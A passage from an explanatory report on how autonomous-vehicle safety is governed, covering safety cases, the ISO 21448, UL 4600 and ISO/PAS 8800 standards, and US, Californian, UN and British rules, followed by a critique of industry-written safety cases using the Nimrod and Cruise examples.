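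The company could repair its argument by limiting the car to 25 mph at night, even without knowing why the detections were late. The car needs about 14.5 metres to stop from that speed, just under the shortest detection distance of 15 metres. But that distance is only the worst result among the bicycles that engineers happened to stage. If they learn that the detector has trouble when a person's outline merges with an object, they can predict similar trouble with prams, wheelchairs and shopping trolleys, and check whether the car detects any of these even later.

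### What the technical standards require

Three standards cover most of this work. Companies can generally choose whether to follow them, unless a law or a contract says otherwise.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction. A detector that misses people pushing bicycles, for example, may be working as its developers built it. The standard calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that expose it a triggering condition. Developers have to look for both, reduce the risk from known dangerous situations, and search for unknown ones. In Tempe, the insufficiency was that the software discarded a pedestrian's history, and the triggering condition was a label that kept changing.

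Koopman led the work on UL 4600, an American standard for safety cases first published in 2020. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes that the safety case has to address, and it requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving. It also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds once the cars are in service. In the example, the company could count late detections per 1,000 night-time encounters. If the count went above one, the company would have to find out why and correct the car or the argument.

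ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It covers how developers choose training data, test a network and monitor it after release. It also requires them to analyse how wrong outputs could arise, for example from gaps in the data. Explanations of a network's behaviour can serve as evidence, but the standard doesn't treat them as necessary for safety.

All three standards require companies to look for failures and analyse them, but none requires them to examine a network's internal activity. The engineers at Woven Planet repaired their planner without doing so, and their analysis would be respectable under any of the three.

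### What the law requires

The law differs much more from place to place than the standards do. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rules | Before driverless service | Afterwards | Who may inspect | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The maker certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards, none of which tests how software drives | Reports of crashes and safety defects | NHTSA | Yes |
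| California | A permit for each stage of testing and for deployment | Reports of crashes, mileage, system failures, stranded cars and hard braking | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Yes, with some parts starting later |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | An audited safety management system, tests and a safety case | Monitoring, incident reports and a data recorder in the car | National approval authorities | Probably from January 2027 |
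| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Technical approval, then authorisation as safe and legal without a driver | Safety data and a yearly review of the fleet's performance | The government and independent investigators | Only in part |

### The United States

NHTSA doesn't approve cars before companies sell them. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards for things like brakes, lights and crash protection. A company can therefore put an automated driving system in a car with ordinary controls without showing the federal government anything about how the system drives. If the cars have a safety defect, the company has to recall them. NHTSA can investigate and, if the company refuses, order a recall. NHTSA's voluntary guidance covers 12 safety topics and encourages companies to publish assessments of their own systems.

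A car without a brake pedal does need federal permission, because the standards were written for cars with human drivers. Amazon's Zoox obtained an exemption in the summer of 2026. Techdirt's Bode reports that NHTSA is investigating Tesla for deploying its Cybercab in Austin without going through the exemption process. In June the government proposed dropping the pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. An exemption is the only federal permission a driverless-car company may need, and it mostly concerns the car's controls and only indirectly how the car drives.

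This may change. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, but it is taking comments until at least July 2027.

A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would make safety cases compulsory. FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026) lists what each would have to contain, including the operational design domain, how well the cars avoid crashes, and how they handle pedestrians and cyclists. Companies would also report their mileage every quarter, which would let outsiders calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. But the bill would override state restrictions. Companies would also certify their own safety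 cases, and Consumer Reports objects that nobody independent would verify them.

A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February. In May it was still waiting for the full committee, according to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

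### California

California requires a company to get permission before its cars may drive. Under rules the DMV adopted in April 2026, the company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to deploy its cars commercially. Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks* gives the minimum as 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks.

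Driving 50,000 miles provides very little statistical evidence. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about two hours. By the 3/m rule, a company that drove 50,000 miles without an injury crash could rule out only injury-crash rates above 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate of 3.77. The requirement can catch a system that is plainly not ready, but any confidence the DMV has in a system's safety must come from the rest of the application.

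The rules for what happens after deployment are stronger. Since July 1, police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must give the DMV details within 72 hours, or 24 hours in serious cases, according to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026). Unlike the federal crash-reporting order, this requirement covers violations that involve no impact.

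Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and start clearing their cars from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. Another rule penalises companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026).

Koopman told Speedway Media that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but that a record of violations lets the DMV act on patterns. The DMV can now do that without taking away a whole permit. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that the agency can restrict particular operations. The November ban on Waymo's freeway driving, for example, let regulators respond to a specific failure mode while the cars kept driving elsewhere.

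### The United Nations regulation

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Under the older treaty, whose members include Japan, Britain and much of Europe, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the newer treaty, under which approvals don't carry over between countries. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each of these countries then starts its own process for adopting some or all of the rules, and must explain why in writing if it decides it can't.

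A company must show that its cars drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, according to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026). It has to argue for this in a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. It also has to show that it manages safety properly as an organisation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

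The car has to store safety data as well. A proposal from May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require cars to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. Such images would have covered the whole Tempe sequence but would not have shown the changing labels, so tracing a similar failure would depend on which other data authorities can get from the company.

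The UN official François Guichard expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. The document explaining how to interpret them is not due for adoption until March, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so authorities may have to judge the first safety cases before it is final.

The rules have no specific requirements for end-to-end models yet. In October Japan proposed that the drafting group look into them. It was concerned that their decision-making is largely opaque, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan suggested identifying the issues and then discussing possible requirements before amending the text. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its next drafts. Until then, a company with an end-to-end model faces the same general requirements as one with a modular system.

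### Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs approval of its technical safety and then authorisation. To be authorised, it must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The government must judge this with regard to a statement of safety principles, and review each year whether the authorised fleet meets them.

The draft statement has ten principles, and most describe how a car should behave, for example by responding to hazards early and interacting safely with emergency services. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* reports that the government decided explainability did not need its own principle. This seems reasonable for a test of how well a car drives, because a car whose decisions are poorly explained may still drive well.

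The Act deals with causes mainly through investigation. It provides for independent inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without assigning blame. It also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or to give safety information that is false or misleading. A law like that might have deterred Cruise's employees from leaving the dragging out of their account, although Cruise eventually faced penalties in the United States too.

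Most of this is not yet in force. The consultation on the principles closed in September, and Parliament has to approve the final version, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. Another consultation, on the wider rules, should begin around the end of the year. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes insurers' access to vehicle data as one of the main unsettled questions, and gives 2027 as the expected start of wider deployment.

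### A document written to persuade

The company that wants to put its cars on the road also writes the safety case. It chooses the claims and the evidence, and its engineers may already believe the cars are safe when they start. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that this invites confirmation bias, since people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. She recommends that they try to show how it could be unsafe instead.

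In the best-known example, a British Nimrod military patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, should have identified the fire risk. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had treated the work as a paperwork exercise and assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years. That record had made them less interested in looking for causes of failure, and about 40% of the hazards they listed were still open.

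Defenders of safety cases reply that independent assessment and stated tests of failure guard against this. But the Nimrod had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which supported signing off the work without checking it properly. An assessor needs the time and skill to look for errors, and must be able to say no without losing the contract. The UN regulation is better in principle, since a public authority can refuse approval. But the authority may have few people who can judge a large neural network, and a company could apply in whichever country it expects to be most lenient.

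Another risk is that authorities end up checking how a company works more than how its cars drive. In October the Netherlands suggested that UN rules should regulate AI in vehicles through an audited management system, partly so that companies wouldn't need new approval for each model update, which would avoid a great deal of delay. But Waymo's August 2025 release introduced a dangerous fault despite the company's elaborate release process.

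Tests of failure are harder to evade, at least if the company writes them down beforehand and has to report the results. Suppose a company claims in its night-time safety case that at most one in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians leads to a late detection, and the true rate is five in 1,000. A fleet that meets 10,000 pedestrians a night would have about 50 late detections on the first night, compared with the 10 allowed. It could take months for a collision to reveal the problem. The weakness is that the test relies on the car's own software to identify late detections. The software can compare when the detector first reported a person with when lidar points first appeared there, but this won't catch cases where the detector never reported anyone.

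Evidence that such indicators predict crashes is still thin. The European Commission tested some on recordings of people's everyday driving, which contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But the gap to the vehicle ahead closes just before many crashes, so this doesn't show that a fleet with more close gaps this month will have more crashes next month. The drivers were also human, and an automated driving system may fail without following anyone too closely.

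Nobody seems to have compared crash rates under safety cases with those under other kinds of rule, and the UN regulation is too new to have produced crash rates to compare. Under the older approaches, Cruise held California permits when its car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and federal self-certification did not stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. A safety case might have prevented either failure, but only if it had included a claim about what the car does after a collision or how long it stays stopped for a bus.
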